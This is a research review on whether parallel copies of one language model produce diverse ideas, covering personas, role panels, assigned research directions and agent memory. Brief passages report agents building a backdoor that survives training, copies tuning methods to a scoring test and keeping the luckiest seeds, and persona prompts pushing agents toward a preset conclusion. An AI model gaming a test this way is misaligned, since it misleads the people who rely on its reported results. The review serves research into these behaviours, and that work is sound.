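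It is also unclear how much a mix of models would help. *Artificial Hivemind* reports average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between answers from different models, not far below those within one model. The 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight models on average. That number would be one if each model's answers were similar only to each other, and Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that it would be about 22 if answers did not depend on the model. So copies of one model resemble each other more than they resemble other models, but the overlap is large.

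### Ten separate answers or one list of ten

Embeddings make it hard to tell a repeated idea from a repeated style. Kirsten and colleagues avoided this problem by counting the names in models' answers. They used 36 prompts that asked ten models to name, or write something about, a well-known member of one of six professions. Ten separate answers to the same prompt contained an average of 1.9 to 4 different valid names, depending on the model. All 100 short articles that Llama 4 wrote about a well-known physicist were about Stephen Hawking.

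They then compared ten separate answers with three other ways of getting ten. The first asked for all ten in a single request. The second repeatedly asked for a different person within one conversation. The third started a new conversation for each answer, but listed the names already used and told the model to avoid them. The table shows the number of different valid names across all 36 prompts for five of the models.

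| Model | Ten separate answers | One request for ten | One conversation | Earlier names excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38 | 117 | 115 | 129 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41 | 96 | 124 | 133 |
| Gemini 3 | 34 | 90 | 151 | 133 |
| Llama 4 | 30 | 101 | 113 | 134 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 85 | 126 | 134 | 106 |

All ten models gave more distinct names with each of the three methods than in separate answers. The weights were the same throughout, so the models could already produce the other names. When a model writes a list, each name becomes part of the context and makes that name less likely to come next. Ten separate copies don't have each other's answers in their context, so each one independently gives the most likely name.

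An organisation can therefore get more variety from ten copies by having one of them write a list and giving each copy a different item. The seed then hardly matters, because the copies have different contexts. However, the list still comes from the same weights, and a model asked for too many items may produce invalid ones. When Kirsten and colleagues continued the exclusions for 100 rounds, Gemini 3 produced an average of 88 valid names per prompt, but 71% of the names from Qwen 2.5, a much smaller model, were invalid.

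Switching models sometimes produced a new method of proof when resampling the same model did not. When asked to prove Fermat's little theorem, a basic result about prime numbers, two Gemini models consistently used induction, while GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 preferred to derive it from a more general theorem of Euler's. After a proof from Gemini, one sample from a GPT model would probably have added a second method, while ten more from Gemini probably would not have.

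## Different roles and personas

A persona can be as short as "You are a cardiologist" or "You doubt that coffee is good for people". When copies with different personas get the same question and facts, any difference between their answers comes from chance or from what the personas bring out of the weights. If one model holds many ways of thinking, as the case for drift assumes, personas should be a very easy way to reach them.

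### Opposite conclusions from the same data

Personas have had their largest effects on agents that analyse data. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 an international survey and asked how immigration affects public support for the welfare state. Twenty agents had the persona of a scientist who wants tougher immigration laws and believes that immigration erodes this support. Another twenty had the persona of a scientist who wants looser laws and believes that immigration does not erode it. Every agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, adjusting its approach as it went, and then picked the result of one of these hundred models as its main finding.

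Agents with a pro-immigration persona tended to find that immigration raises support for welfare, while those with an anti-immigration persona tended to find that it lowers support. On average, their estimates differed by 0.020, or 2 percentage points of support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. Among 42 human teams that had analysed the same data, those with opposing views differed by 0.028, so the gap between the personas was 72% as large as the human gap. Opposing personas also split the agents on three other questions, about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

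In the first round the two personas produced nearly the same results, and the gap grew as each agent decided what to try next. The choice of how to measure immigration mattered most. Statistical models that used the share of immigrants already living in a country tended to give negative results, while those that used recent migration flows tended to give positive ones. Pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using flows. The agents also interpreted similar results differently. When simple models gave small negative effects, an anti-immigration agent took them as consistent evidence that immigration lowers support. A pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted the results, and planned to control for those differences. The gap widened again at the last step, because agents tended to pick a final result that suited their persona.

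Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which destroyed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two sides still reached opposite conclusions, with a gap of 0.008, so personas can create disagreement even when the data contain no real link. Yet an AI reviewer running GPT-5.4 found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports on the four questions, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40.

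Besides stating a belief, the pro-immigration prompt told the agent to approach its analysis from that perspective and to trust its own judgment about which findings were credible. Every round began with an instruction to agents on both sides to recall their perspective. An organisation that gave each copy its persona only once might see less divergence. The agents also exaggerated the divide on one measure, with a gap between the two sides' Z-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) about nine times as large as the gap between the human teams.

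Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found much weaker effects when a persona only stated a belief. They ran about 5,000 analyses with four models on three questions, such as whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Sceptical agents, which expected the hypothesis to be false, and agents that expected it to be true differed only modestly in how often they judged it supported. The large effects came from personas with orders to look for support. The most extreme prompt told the agent to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis and that the user didn't care how. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between this persona and the sceptical one, depending on the question. An AI auditor rejected 57% of the extreme persona's analyses and 21% of the sceptical persona's.

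The two studies may be compatible. The agents in the immigration study showed almost no gap after one round, and the gap reached its full size after nine more rounds, each with a reminder. Bertran and colleagues asked for a single analysis, with no set rounds or reminders. They also fixed in advance the quantity that each agent had to estimate, but this can't fully explain the difference in results, because Miao and colleagues found a similar gap under the same restriction. The studies also used different models and data, and nobody has tested whether the number of rounds accounts for the difference.

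Unlike the two copies that investigated the bacterium, the two sides here have seen the same data, so their disagreement does not come from separate evidence. A manager who reads a report from each side learns how much the answer depends on the method, but nothing about immigration beyond what the data already contained. Miao and colleagues used this by pooling all the statistical models that pro, anti and neutral agents had tried. Of the 4,392 models that passed review, 71% gave a negative estimate. About 80% of the human teams' analyses used a type of model that the agents had also used. Three personas were therefore enough for copies of one model to cover much of the range of methods that dozens of human teams had used. When the researchers rebuilt the collection with GPT-5.4, the ranking of the human results by how extreme they were stayed almost the same (a correlation of 0.93).

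### A wider range of opinions

A persona can affect a copy's opinions without telling it which side to take. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) asked seven models 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot users, using 20 personas at four levels of detail. The shortest version gave only an occupation, such as "You are an elementary school teacher", and an instruction to respond from that perspective. The longest added age, race, income, religion, politics and about 150 words of life story. A separate model extracted the opinions from each answer, leaving out self-descriptions such as "as a teacher", and Yao measured the average distance between the opinions' embeddings.

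On most models, the occupation alone produced most of the gain. It increased the average distance about 2.5 times as much as the best of four simple alternatives, a set of five personality descriptions. Asking the model to consider diverse perspectives and raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 each had almost no effect. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location to the occupation did not reliably help, and on three models it reduced the spread. Yao suggests that an occupation may call up a broad range of associations while demographic details push the model towards stereotypes, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

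The apparent size of the gain depends on the measure. For single answers, going from no persona to the full life story increased the average distance between opinions by 13.6%. When Yao grouped similar opinions and compared samples of equal size, the number of groups rose by 46%.

Using more personas increased the diversity of opinions more than using longer ones. Yao divided the 20 personas into four sets of five, and 59% to 82% of the kinds of opinion in one set had no close match in another. For two random halves of the answers without personas, the figure was about 30%. This comparison somewhat overstates the personas' effect, because the sets of five were smaller than the halves, and smaller sets overlap less by chance. The questions covered subjects like capitalism and AI art, where many answers are reasonable, and none of the measures assessed the quality of the opinions. Assigning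 an occupation might help less in a search for research ideas, where most of the unusual suggestions could be useless.

### Specialists with the same errors

In medical diagnosis, personas made much less difference to which cases copies got wrong. *Social Chain of Thought* (Coburn, Sanner and Silver, 2026) used 570 written cases, each with a list of the diagnoses physicians thought worth considering. The model Qwen-2.5-32B generated five relevant medical specialists for each case, and a copy of the same model played each one. At a fixed temperature, errors correlated at 0.690 between copies with the same persona and at 0.648 between copies with different personas. With Gemma-4, the correlations were 0.667 and 0.644.

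The formula for independent copies shows how little this changes for a hundred copies of Qwen:

- With the same persona, they are worth 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.690), or about 1.4 independent copies.
- With different personas, they are worth 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.648), or about 1.5.

Even this small gain is uncertain. The figure for the same persona comes from only seven pairs of copies, and its 95% interval (0.645 to 0.737) overlaps the interval for different personas (0.633 to 0.662). The calculation also assumes that a hundred personas would differ from each other as much as a few specialists do, though a real hospital would soon run out of relevant specialties. Coburn and colleagues did not compare Qwen's errors with a different model's on the same cases, so the 0.65 can't be attributed to shared weights alone.

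The formula also describes averages, whereas a panel of doctors can pool its suggestions. The five specialists in the study listed diagnoses separately, merged the lists, discussed them and voted. Their final list contained 60.7% of the correct diagnoses, compared with 53.1% for one ordinary answer and 53.7% for 35 ordinary answers combined by majority vote. The gain could come from the personas or from the different method of combining answers. A majority vote drops a diagnosis that only a few samples mention, while a merged list keeps it, at least until the final vote. A fair test would put five copies with the same persona through the whole procedure, which the study did not do.

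A rough calculation suggests that pooling could account for most of the gain. Suppose each of two copies misses a share q = 47% of the correct diagnoses, and their misses have the same correlations as the errors above. By the definition of r, the share that both miss is

q² + r × q(1 − q)

This is 39% with the same persona and 38% with different ones. A merged list would therefore contain 61% or 62% of the correct diagnoses, compared with 53% from one copy. Nearly all of the improvement comes from having a second list, and the different persona adds about one percentage point. (Merged lists also collect more wrong diagnoses, which is why the panel needed a vote at the end.)

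### A sceptic, an advocate and an expert

Some roles make copies' errors less correlated. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat judge whether a given text supported a claim. A sceptic looked for contradictions and gaps, an advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and a domain expert checked that the text covered every detail of the claim. The table shows the correlations between their errors on six sets of claims.

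| Claims | Sceptic and advocate | Sceptic and expert | Advocate and expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from Wikipedia | 0.288 | 0.405 | 0.927 |
| Scientific claims | 0.375 | 0.532 | 0.888 |
| Answers based on retrieved documents | 0.521 | 0.766 | 0.762 |
| Wikipedia facts with subtle edits | 0.527 | 0.733 | 0.671 |
| Answers to general questions | 0.790 | 0.853 | 0.925 |
| Four Wikipedia claims joined together | 0.983 | 0.867 | 0.867 |

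The advocate and the expert made nearly the same errors on most sets, despite their different instructions. The sceptic differed from both on the Wikipedia and scientific claims, but hardly at all on the joined claims. The panel rejected almost all of the joined claims and recognised fewer than 4% of the combinations that the text fully supported, so all three copies failed on the same items. These correlations are hard to compare with those for medical specialists. The three roles read each other's arguments before their final verdicts, which may have made those verdicts more alike, and Ji did not test a pair of copies with the same role as a baseline.

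The sceptic's low correlations may not reflect valuable diversity, because a role can lower the correlation without adding any knowledge. For example, two copies with the same weights might read the same text and give each of 100 claims the same score for how well the text supports it. Their verdicts would then differ only because the sceptic accepts claims with high scores, while the advocate also accepts those with middling scores.

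| Score | Claims that the text supports | Claims that it does not support | Sceptic | Advocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 35 | 5 | accepts | accepts |
| Middling | 10 | 10 | rejects | accepts |
| Low | 5 | 35 | rejects | rejects |

The sceptic misjudges 20 claims, of which 5 are unsupported claims with high scores and 15 are supported claims with middling or low ones. The advocate also misjudges 20, including 10 of the same claims. Their error correlation is (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.375, the same as for the sceptic and the advocate on scientific claims. By the formula, the pair is equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. Yet no rule for combining their verdicts can bring the errors below 20, because when they disagree, the claim is as likely to be supported as not, and when they agree, their 10 shared errors can't be told apart from their correct verdicts.

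Ji found several signs that real roles work in this way. Arguments in the second round added little to those in the first. The panel's gains and losses relative to a single judge came mostly from accepting more claims or rejecting more, though this comparison is loose because the single judge was a different model. Ji also used an automated search to rewrite the role prompts in seven ways. The best rewrite raised accuracy on 120 new items from 53.3% to 59.2% by giving correct verdicts on seven items on which the panel had previously abstained. This is only tentative evidence of improvement, because repeated runs of the original prompts varied by about 3 points. No other rewrite solved an item that the best one missed, and 49 of the 120 items stayed wrong under all eight versions of the prompts.

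The panel's voting rule also limited what the sceptic could contribute. Two votes decided a verdict, so the advocate and the expert, who made nearly the same errors, could outvote the sceptic. A manager who adds roles without checking whether their errors are correlated may give one point of view two votes.

### Whether personas reason differently

Human colleagues differ in how they reason as well as in what they believe. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personas reproduce these differences by comparing 473 adults with simulated populations of 471 agents each. Every agent's prompt described a person's age, background, personality, enjoyment of hard thinking and level of "cognitive reflection", the tendency to question an answer that springs to mind. The agents then filled in questionnaires and took two four-question reasoning tests. One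 question described a hole measuring 3 feet in every direction and asked for the volume of dirt inside it. The tempting answer is 27 cubic feet, but the right one is zero, because a hole is empty.

On the questionnaires, agents described themselves much as their prompts had described them. But on the reasoning tests, every agent in all four populations that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every question correctly, including agents whose personas were supposed to be unreflective. Only 8% of people got full marks on the new reasoning test that the researchers put together.

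Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes gave the tempting wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 5 gave them about as often as people did on the older test, and mostly on the same questions. But individual agents varied differently from people. In these three populations, 49% to 82% of agents got full marks on the new test, and most of the others got no more than one question right. Agents' scores on the two tests correlated at 0.88 to 0.97, compared with 0.36 in people. The persona seems largely to determine whether an agent answers carefully throughout, whereas a person who falls for one trick question may well get the next one right.

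The agents also shared habits when they wrote about everyday decisions, such as what to do when a social media video contradicts a doctor's advice about a medicine. Weatherhead and colleagues checked the responses for 15 behaviours, and each simulated population showed between 8 and 11 of them at least 20 percentage points more often than people did. Agents with all kinds of persona were unusually keen to consult regulators and official guidance. This might be an AI assistant's default manner showing through the persona, or the model's stereotype of a careful person. More reflective personas consulted regulators more often, which counts against a fixed default, but the study does not settle which explanation is right. It also did not test whether later training, for example on reasoning problems, made Claude Sonnet 4.6 unable to play someone who reasons badly.

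Even when a persona does produce wrong answers, an organisation gains little from them. An agent playing a careless thinker makes errors that the other copies avoid, which lowers the correlation between the copies' errors by making that agent worse. A useful persona would instead avoid an error that the other copies make.

### Why opinions might move more than errors

One explanation is that a persona changes a model's answers more when the model gives the possible answers similar probabilities. Suppose a persona multiplies the odds of one answer over another by four. If an AI analyst starts at even odds between two reasonable ways of measuring immigration, opposing personas move the chance of choosing the first to 80% and 20%. The copies then often make different choices, and these differences can add up over ten rounds of analysis. But if the model favours a wrong answer to a factual question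 by 99 to 1, a persona that favours the right answer by the same factor still leaves the odds at about 25 to 1 against it, so the copy gets the question wrong 96% of the time.

On this account, a persona's effect depends more on how undecided the model is than on whether the question is about opinion or fact. Personas should therefore change errors too when the model is close to undecided, or when an error depends on a choice that the persona influences. In the shuffled immigration data, for example, the right answer was no effect, and the two personas erred in opposite directions. Averaging their estimates would cancel some of the error, but only because the researchers had chosen opposite biases.

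The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. The experiment with the three judges supports the part about thresholds, but only for one model and one kind of task. The study of reasoning tests gave the same agents both questionnaires and problems with right answers, and personas affected the questionnaire answers more reliably. But it tested whether personas could make a model reason worse, not whether they could correct its mistakes. None of these studies compared the probabilities of a model's answers with and without a persona to check whether personas have the most effect on close calls.

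The personas that researchers chose may also explain part of the contrast. In the immigration study, the personas had opposing views on the question under study, while the medical specialists had a field of expertise and no stake in any particular diagnosis. The sceptic, whose role leaned towards one verdict, differed from the advocate more than the expert did on every set of claims except the joined ones. A better test would give some copies a stance and others only a profession, and ask them all the same mix of opinion and factual questions.

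## Different research assignments

Assignments separate copies more directly than personas do, since a copy told to study batteries won't write about vaccines. Separating copies is harder when they all work on a single problem with many possible approaches. If a thousand copies would all try the same approach first, an organisation could give each a different starting point. Researchers at Anthropic tested this twice in 2026, with different results.

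### Nine copies on one research problem

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described teams of Claude Opus 4.6 copies working on an open problem: how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. This is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model judged which of two chatbot replies was better, and a larger model, the student, learned from those imperfect judgments. The score was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

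score = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

A score of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as it would have if all the labels had been correct. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23.

They then compared two teams of nine copies. Each copy ran its own experiments, submitted results for scoring as often as it liked, and shared findings with its team on a forum. Each copy in the directed team also got its own deliberately vague research direction, while copies in the undirected team got no separate directions. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, mentions one direction to try interpretability tools (methods for examining what happens inside a model) and another to try reweighting the training data.

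The directed team reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The undirected team reached a little under 0.69, almost three times the human researchers' score, but left about ten times as much of the gap open as the directed team did.

To track the variety of ideas, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every proposal into one of eleven families: self-training (a model learns from its own predictions), ensembles (several models combined), data filtering (doubtful examples dropped), curricula (examples presented in a chosen order), distillation, confidence weighting, loss functions, unsupervised elicitation, model internals, evolutionary methods and "other". At each step, they calculated the share of active copies working in each family and the entropy of those shares.

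The highest possible entropy for nine copies is log2 9, or 3.17 bits, when each works in a different family. Six copies on self-training and three on ensembles would give 0.92 bits. Copies that chose among the eleven families at random would average about 2.5 bits, because some would pick the same family by chance. Wen and colleagues plotted their results as curves without stating the values in the text. They report that the directed copies stayed spread out, while the undirected copies quickly crowded into a few families such as self-training, a pattern they call entropy collapse.

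### How much the directions explain

Each condition had only one team. Wen and colleagues calculated a 90% interval for the entropy by resampling individual copies, but copies that read the same forum are not independent. The interval therefore doesn't measure how much a second undirected team might have differed. If one copy had an early success with self-training and posted it, others might have followed for that reason alone.

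However, there are signs that Claude favours self-training even without a forum. While developing the system, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the pool was heavily skewed towards a few directions, again including self-training. Further rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but didn't remove it. These are preliminary findings from development runs. They also show a limit of asking for a list, which worked well when Kirsten and colleagues wanted the names of well-known people, but works less well for research ideas because two items on the list can easily be variants of one method.

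The scores also need some caution. The copies could submit as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test, and some retrained models with many random seeds and kept the luckiest. The directed team's best method still scored 0.94 on mathematics problems and 0.47 on programming problems, but one of the top methods made no significant difference when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. Both teams had the same opportunities to exploit the test, so these problems cast more doubt on the 0.97 score than on the gap between the teams.

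Spreading out might have helped because a team's score was the score of its best method, so one success was enough. If only one of the eleven families leads to an excellent method and nobody knows which, a team that covers three families has a 27% chance of including it, and a team that covers nine has an 82% chance. But if the copies' favourite family is the excellent one, a team that concentrates on it loses nothing and has more copies to refine the method.

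Initial preferences seem to have been a poor guide to what would work on this problem. The copies succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. One of the copies' methods, which kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best fit the strong model's internal representation of which texts are similar, scored 0.75.

### Teams that started from human ideas

Anthropic's second, larger study was published in August 2026. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 that tried to train bad behaviour out of small models. They worked on ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). The score measured what share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method closed, averaged over several tests. The copies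 shared a forum and a ranking of all the methods tried so far, and they began with a literature survey that other AI agents had prepared.

The copies working on a given problem usually settled on one method. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation. The most common method differed between problems, and Anthropic notes in its summary that the copies mostly converged on methods favoured in the research literature.

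Chen and colleagues then tested whether human guidance improved the results. They collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each. In each of 30 runs, the team received one of these ideas and was told to implement it faithfully, then improve it, and to switch to another approach only if that clearly worked better. These teams did about as well as teams in 30 runs without a human idea. But this result provides little evidence about diversity, because all five copies in a team started from the same idea.

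A smaller experiment did vary the starting points, for teams working on jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards. Teams got no human idea, one shared idea, or five different ideas, one per copy, with seven runs of each kind. The researchers sorted the methods into eight families and computed the entropy over eleven consecutive methods at a time, so the values are not directly comparable with those from April.

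| | Entropy | Equally common families |
|---|---|---|
| Five different ideas, at the start | 1.9 bits | 3.7 |
| One shared idea, at the start | 1.5 bits | 2.8 |
| All three kinds of team, second half of the run | about 0.4 bits | 1.3 |

The teams with five ideas lost their lead in diversity within about 20 methods, or roughly four per copy. The three kinds of team reached similar scores. Those without human ideas scored highest, but the difference was within the margin of error.

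This is good evidence that copies can converge even when they start from different points. It is weaker evidence that diversity has no value, because the teams with five ideas were more diverse only for a short time. The runs do not show what five copies would have achieved if they had kept to five different approaches.

Chen and colleagues also report that breadth of exploration did not correlate with performance. Across the ten problems, diversity stayed roughly flat or fell slightly while scores rose. However, they plotted the best score so far, which cannot fall, so it would have risen whether or not diversity helped.

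The human ideas may also have been too close to what the copies would have tried anyway. On deception, the best human idea and the best AI method both worked mainly by training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives without pressure. AI judges rated the novelty of human ideas at 36 out of 100 on sycophancy and 41 on power seeking, compared with 39 and 42 for the copies' winning methods. The human researchers had all published on at least one of the problems, and the copies had read papers from the same field. So the copies may have converged partly because of the literature rather than because of anything peculiar to their weights.

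### Why directions lasted in one study and not the other

The two studies differ in too many ways to identify one cause. The April directions were vague, while the August ideas were complete proposals with a training objective and data sources. A copy told to use interpretability tools can try dozens of methods and still follow its direction, but a copy given one detailed proposal may find that the proposal scores badly and have no alternative except the top-ranked method. This would explain the results, but neither study compared vague and specific directions from people on the same problem. The April result might also be partly luck, since it comes from one pair of teams.

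The quality of the copies' first choice probably matters too. When a good method is already well known, copies can all use it and still do well. In *Athanor* (2026), four copies of one model had to turn a base model into a useful assistant. They settled on one recipe early and tested few alternatives. After 104 hours, their model still scored 67.3 on the main set of tests, compared with 66.5 for the version released by the base model's developer. They might have done better with more diversity, and *Athanor* describes the number of different ideas as the clearest limit on the copies' work.

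### What happens when a run is repeated

If similar approaches come from the model itself, repeating a whole project should produce them again. The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, which runs groups of four to six Claude agents on research tasks, repeated two of its projects in 2026. In one, the agents had to build a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost at once, so they switched to harder tests of their own design. This surprised the researchers, who ran the project again with one fewer agent. The new group also concluded that the score was no longer informative, built stronger tests and tried equivalent strategies.

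The other project was to write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had taken over the AI safety community. In both runs, the agents looked into Inspect, a software framework for testing AI models, and found a Claude model written into the code of one of its test suites. They then calculated what percentage of the changes to Inspect's code Claude had written and used this as their main evidence, although the researchers had not suggested the idea.

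The match is striking, especially as the two runs differed in length and number of agents. However, the original run used Claude Fable 5 and the repeat used Claude Opus 4.8, which have different weights. The match is therefore evidence of a resemblance within a family of models, and we can't infer from it how much more alike two groups of exact copies would be. People also notice one odd coincidence more readily than many small differences, and Arcadia Impact did not count how many of the agents' ideas appeared in both runs and how many in only one. If the agents were already using Inspect for the project, it was also a natural place to look.

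*Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control* (2026) reports the opposite experience. Its AI agent searched for a way to control transmission power in mobile networks, and a colleague who ran a similar project with comparable instructions got a different design and a lower score. The paper explains that sampling determines which hypothesis the agent states next, and one early difference redirects the rest of the search. The instructions were only comparable, so some of the difference may have come from the context.

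The reports don't necessarily conflict, because Arcadia Impact compared general strategies, while the other project compared finished designs. Two engineers might both choose a suspension bridge and still draw quite different bridges. An organisation looking for new approaches may gain little from different versions of the same one.

### Dividing a list that already exists

Copies sometimes duplicate work because of the task, not because they think alike. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions, in two weeks. No agent was in charge, and each usually picked what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. To reserve a task, an agent created a file named after it. If another agent tried to reserve the same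 task, the version-control software forced it to choose a different one.

This worked well while the compiler was failing many separate tests, since each agent could take a different one. Later, each agent tried to compile a different small program. But when they moved on to the Linux kernel, which is one enormous task, all the agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so having 16 of them did not help.

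Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. In each test, GCC compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler compiled the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files the agents' compiler had compiled. This let different agents find and fix different bugs.

Identical weights probably had little to do with the original problem, because sixteen human programmers compiling the same kernel would have run into the same bug. The solution also did not require the agents to think differently, since a random choice of files was enough to separate them.

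Carlini could divide the work at random because the kernel's files already existed as a list. For a research problem, someone first has to list new approaches, and when Claude did this for the weak-to-strong problem, too many of the entries were self-training. Reserving tasks by name would not stop two copies from pursuing the same idea under different names, and no copy can reserve an approach that none of them has thought of.

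Carlini also gave some agents special jobs. One merged duplicate code, another improved the compiler's speed, and a third criticised the design from the point of view of an experienced Rust programmer. These assignments made the agents' work different, but it was Carlini who saw that the jobs were needed.

### Who supplies the directions

In the April experiment, the researchers supplied the directions that the undirected team lacked. The newsletter Import AI (2026) calls this the only meaningful human role in the research. That's a slight exaggeration, since people also chose the problem and built the scoring system.

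The copies still had to work out most of each method themselves, because a hint to use interpretability tools gives almost no information about how to solve the problem. Their weights must therefore have contained the skills for approaches they seldom chose without prompting. This supports the claim that different contexts can lead one model to work in different ways. It gives less support to the idea that copies will diverge on their own, because a person introduced the initial differences between their contexts.

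The person choosing the directions may not need much insight. Many directions succeeded against the researchers' expectations, so a list chosen with little care might have worked nearly as well as a carefully chosen one. Wen and colleagues suggest that research of this kind may need diversity more than good taste. However, this depends on quick tests. Each training run in their experiment took less than two hours, so a bad idea wasted little time. When one experiment takes a year, researchers can't try every direction on a list.

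Scale is another difficulty, because a person can write nine directions in an afternoon but not ten thousand. One option is to combine shorter lists. For example, 20 methods, 25 datasets and 20 kinds of model give 10,000 combinations, and software could assign one to each copy. No two copies would have the same assignment, but every assignment would be drawn from the 65 items that someone had thought to include.

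Software can also push copies away from their usual choices. Chen and colleagues repeated two of their projects with a filter in which another model, Claude Sonnet 5, searched the literature and rejected any proposal it didn't rate as surprising enough. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking, well above the ratings of the human ideas. On the main score, the filtered run did better on sycophancy and about equally well on power seeking. In a separate test based on simulated conversations, the more novel method was much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. With one filtered run per problem, it's hard to say whether the filter improves results, but the runs do show that the copies could produce less familiar ideas without a person suggesting any.

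Evolutionary search, another automatic method, favours approaches that have had few attempts, even if their scores are low so far. Wen and colleagues point out that it scores each idea only by its result. If a training run fails because of a bad setting, the search may abandon the whole approach, whereas an agent that reads the run's records could fix the setting and try again.

Directions could also come from the literature. For the August study, an AI agent read the research on each problem and listed seven to ten families of methods. Chen and colleagues used these lists only to label what the copies had proposed. They could instead have assigned each copy one family and required the copy to use only methods from that family, which would have tested whether a model can organise its own copies' diversity. Such a list would still come from human work and would leave out any approach that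 nobody had published.

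## Separate memories over long runs

An organisation can assign directions only after someone has thought of them. Memory could make copies differ without this planning, because each copy writes notes as it works and rereads them before its next task.

### How an agent's memory works

A copy loses its context when a session ends, so anything it will need later has to go into a file or database outside the model. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemBubble*, describe three steps. A writing procedure W turns the history of the copy's work, H, into a store of notes, M. When a new request q arrives, a retrieval procedure R picks out the notes r that seem relevant. The copy then answers with both the request and those notes in its context:

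M = W(H), r = R(M, q), y ~ p(y | weights, q, r)

In many systems each copy writes its own memory notes, so the same weights determine what it records, how it phrases each note and how it interprets the note later. If a model treats failed experiments as not worth recording, a thousand copies could keep different lab diaries that all omit the failures.

Small early differences between copies can still grow over a long run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of one model on the same programming task at temperature 0. The first 93 tokens were identical, then a slight difference led to a different first command, and only one run solved the task. The difference would end there if the copies had no memory, but copies with memory would write different notes about what had happened. Those notes would affect what each copy tried next, and therefore what it could write about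 later.

Pólya's urn, a model from probability theory, shows how this feedback works. Suppose a copy's memory starts with one note in favour of method A and one in favour of method B. The copy picks a note at random, uses that method and adds another note in favour of it. After many rounds, the share of notes favouring A is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, so identical copies end up with very different habits. But if the memory starts with nine notes for A and one for B, only about 0.2% of copies settle on using B more than A. In both cases the average share across many copies stays where it began, at 50% or 90%, so separate histories can make individual copies differ without changing the group's overall preference.

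### Ten agents with no past

In an early experiment described in *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) placed ten agents with no personality or memories on a 50 by 50 grid. All ten used the same small model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and their prompts differed only in the agent's name and position. At each of 100 steps, an agent exchanged messages with any other agents within five squares, rewrote a short summary of its situation and chose where to move.

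The agents came to differ on several measures. Those that had met others tended to stay put more often. Embeddings of their memories spread widely, while their messages, which they shared with neighbours, clustered around a few topics. A program that scores emotion in text detected mostly joy, with occasional rises in fear, love, sadness or anger in particular agents. On a 93-question Myers-Briggs personality test, nine of the ten agents had the same type at the start. By the end there were five types, the most common shared by four agents, and the entropy of the type distribution had risen from 0.47 to 2.05 bits.

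This is thin evidence. The model dates from 2023, and Takata and colleagues follow one simulation in detail. The agents started near the midpoint on three of the four personality scales, so a few changed answers could flip an agent's type. The study also had no group of agents that kept notes without meeting anyone, so it is hard to tell whether conversation mattered or whether any accumulated text would have had the same effect.

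Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, included such a group. They gave eight copies of a Qwen model one of two briefs about a public budget. Some groups then discussed it for 30 rounds. In others, each copy used the same number of model calls for private reflection, and a third kind of group did nothing. All the copies took a short personality test, unrelated to budgets, before and after. The table shows the average change, summed over five traits.

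| Between the two tests | Community grants | Workforce budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Private reflection | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Discussion | 1.68 | 1.63 |

Compared with groups that did nothing, private reflection produced about three quarters as much extra change as discussion did, and the difference between the two could be chance. So a copy's own accumulated text can shift its answers on unrelated questions without any contact with other copies. But the extra change was small, only about 0.18 points per trait even with discussion.

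The copies sometimes changed in the same direction rather than growing apart. In all eight groups that discussed the grants, extraversion and neuroticism rose relative to the groups that did nothing. In the workforce discussions, agreeableness fell in all eight groups.

### Thirteen copies on identical islands

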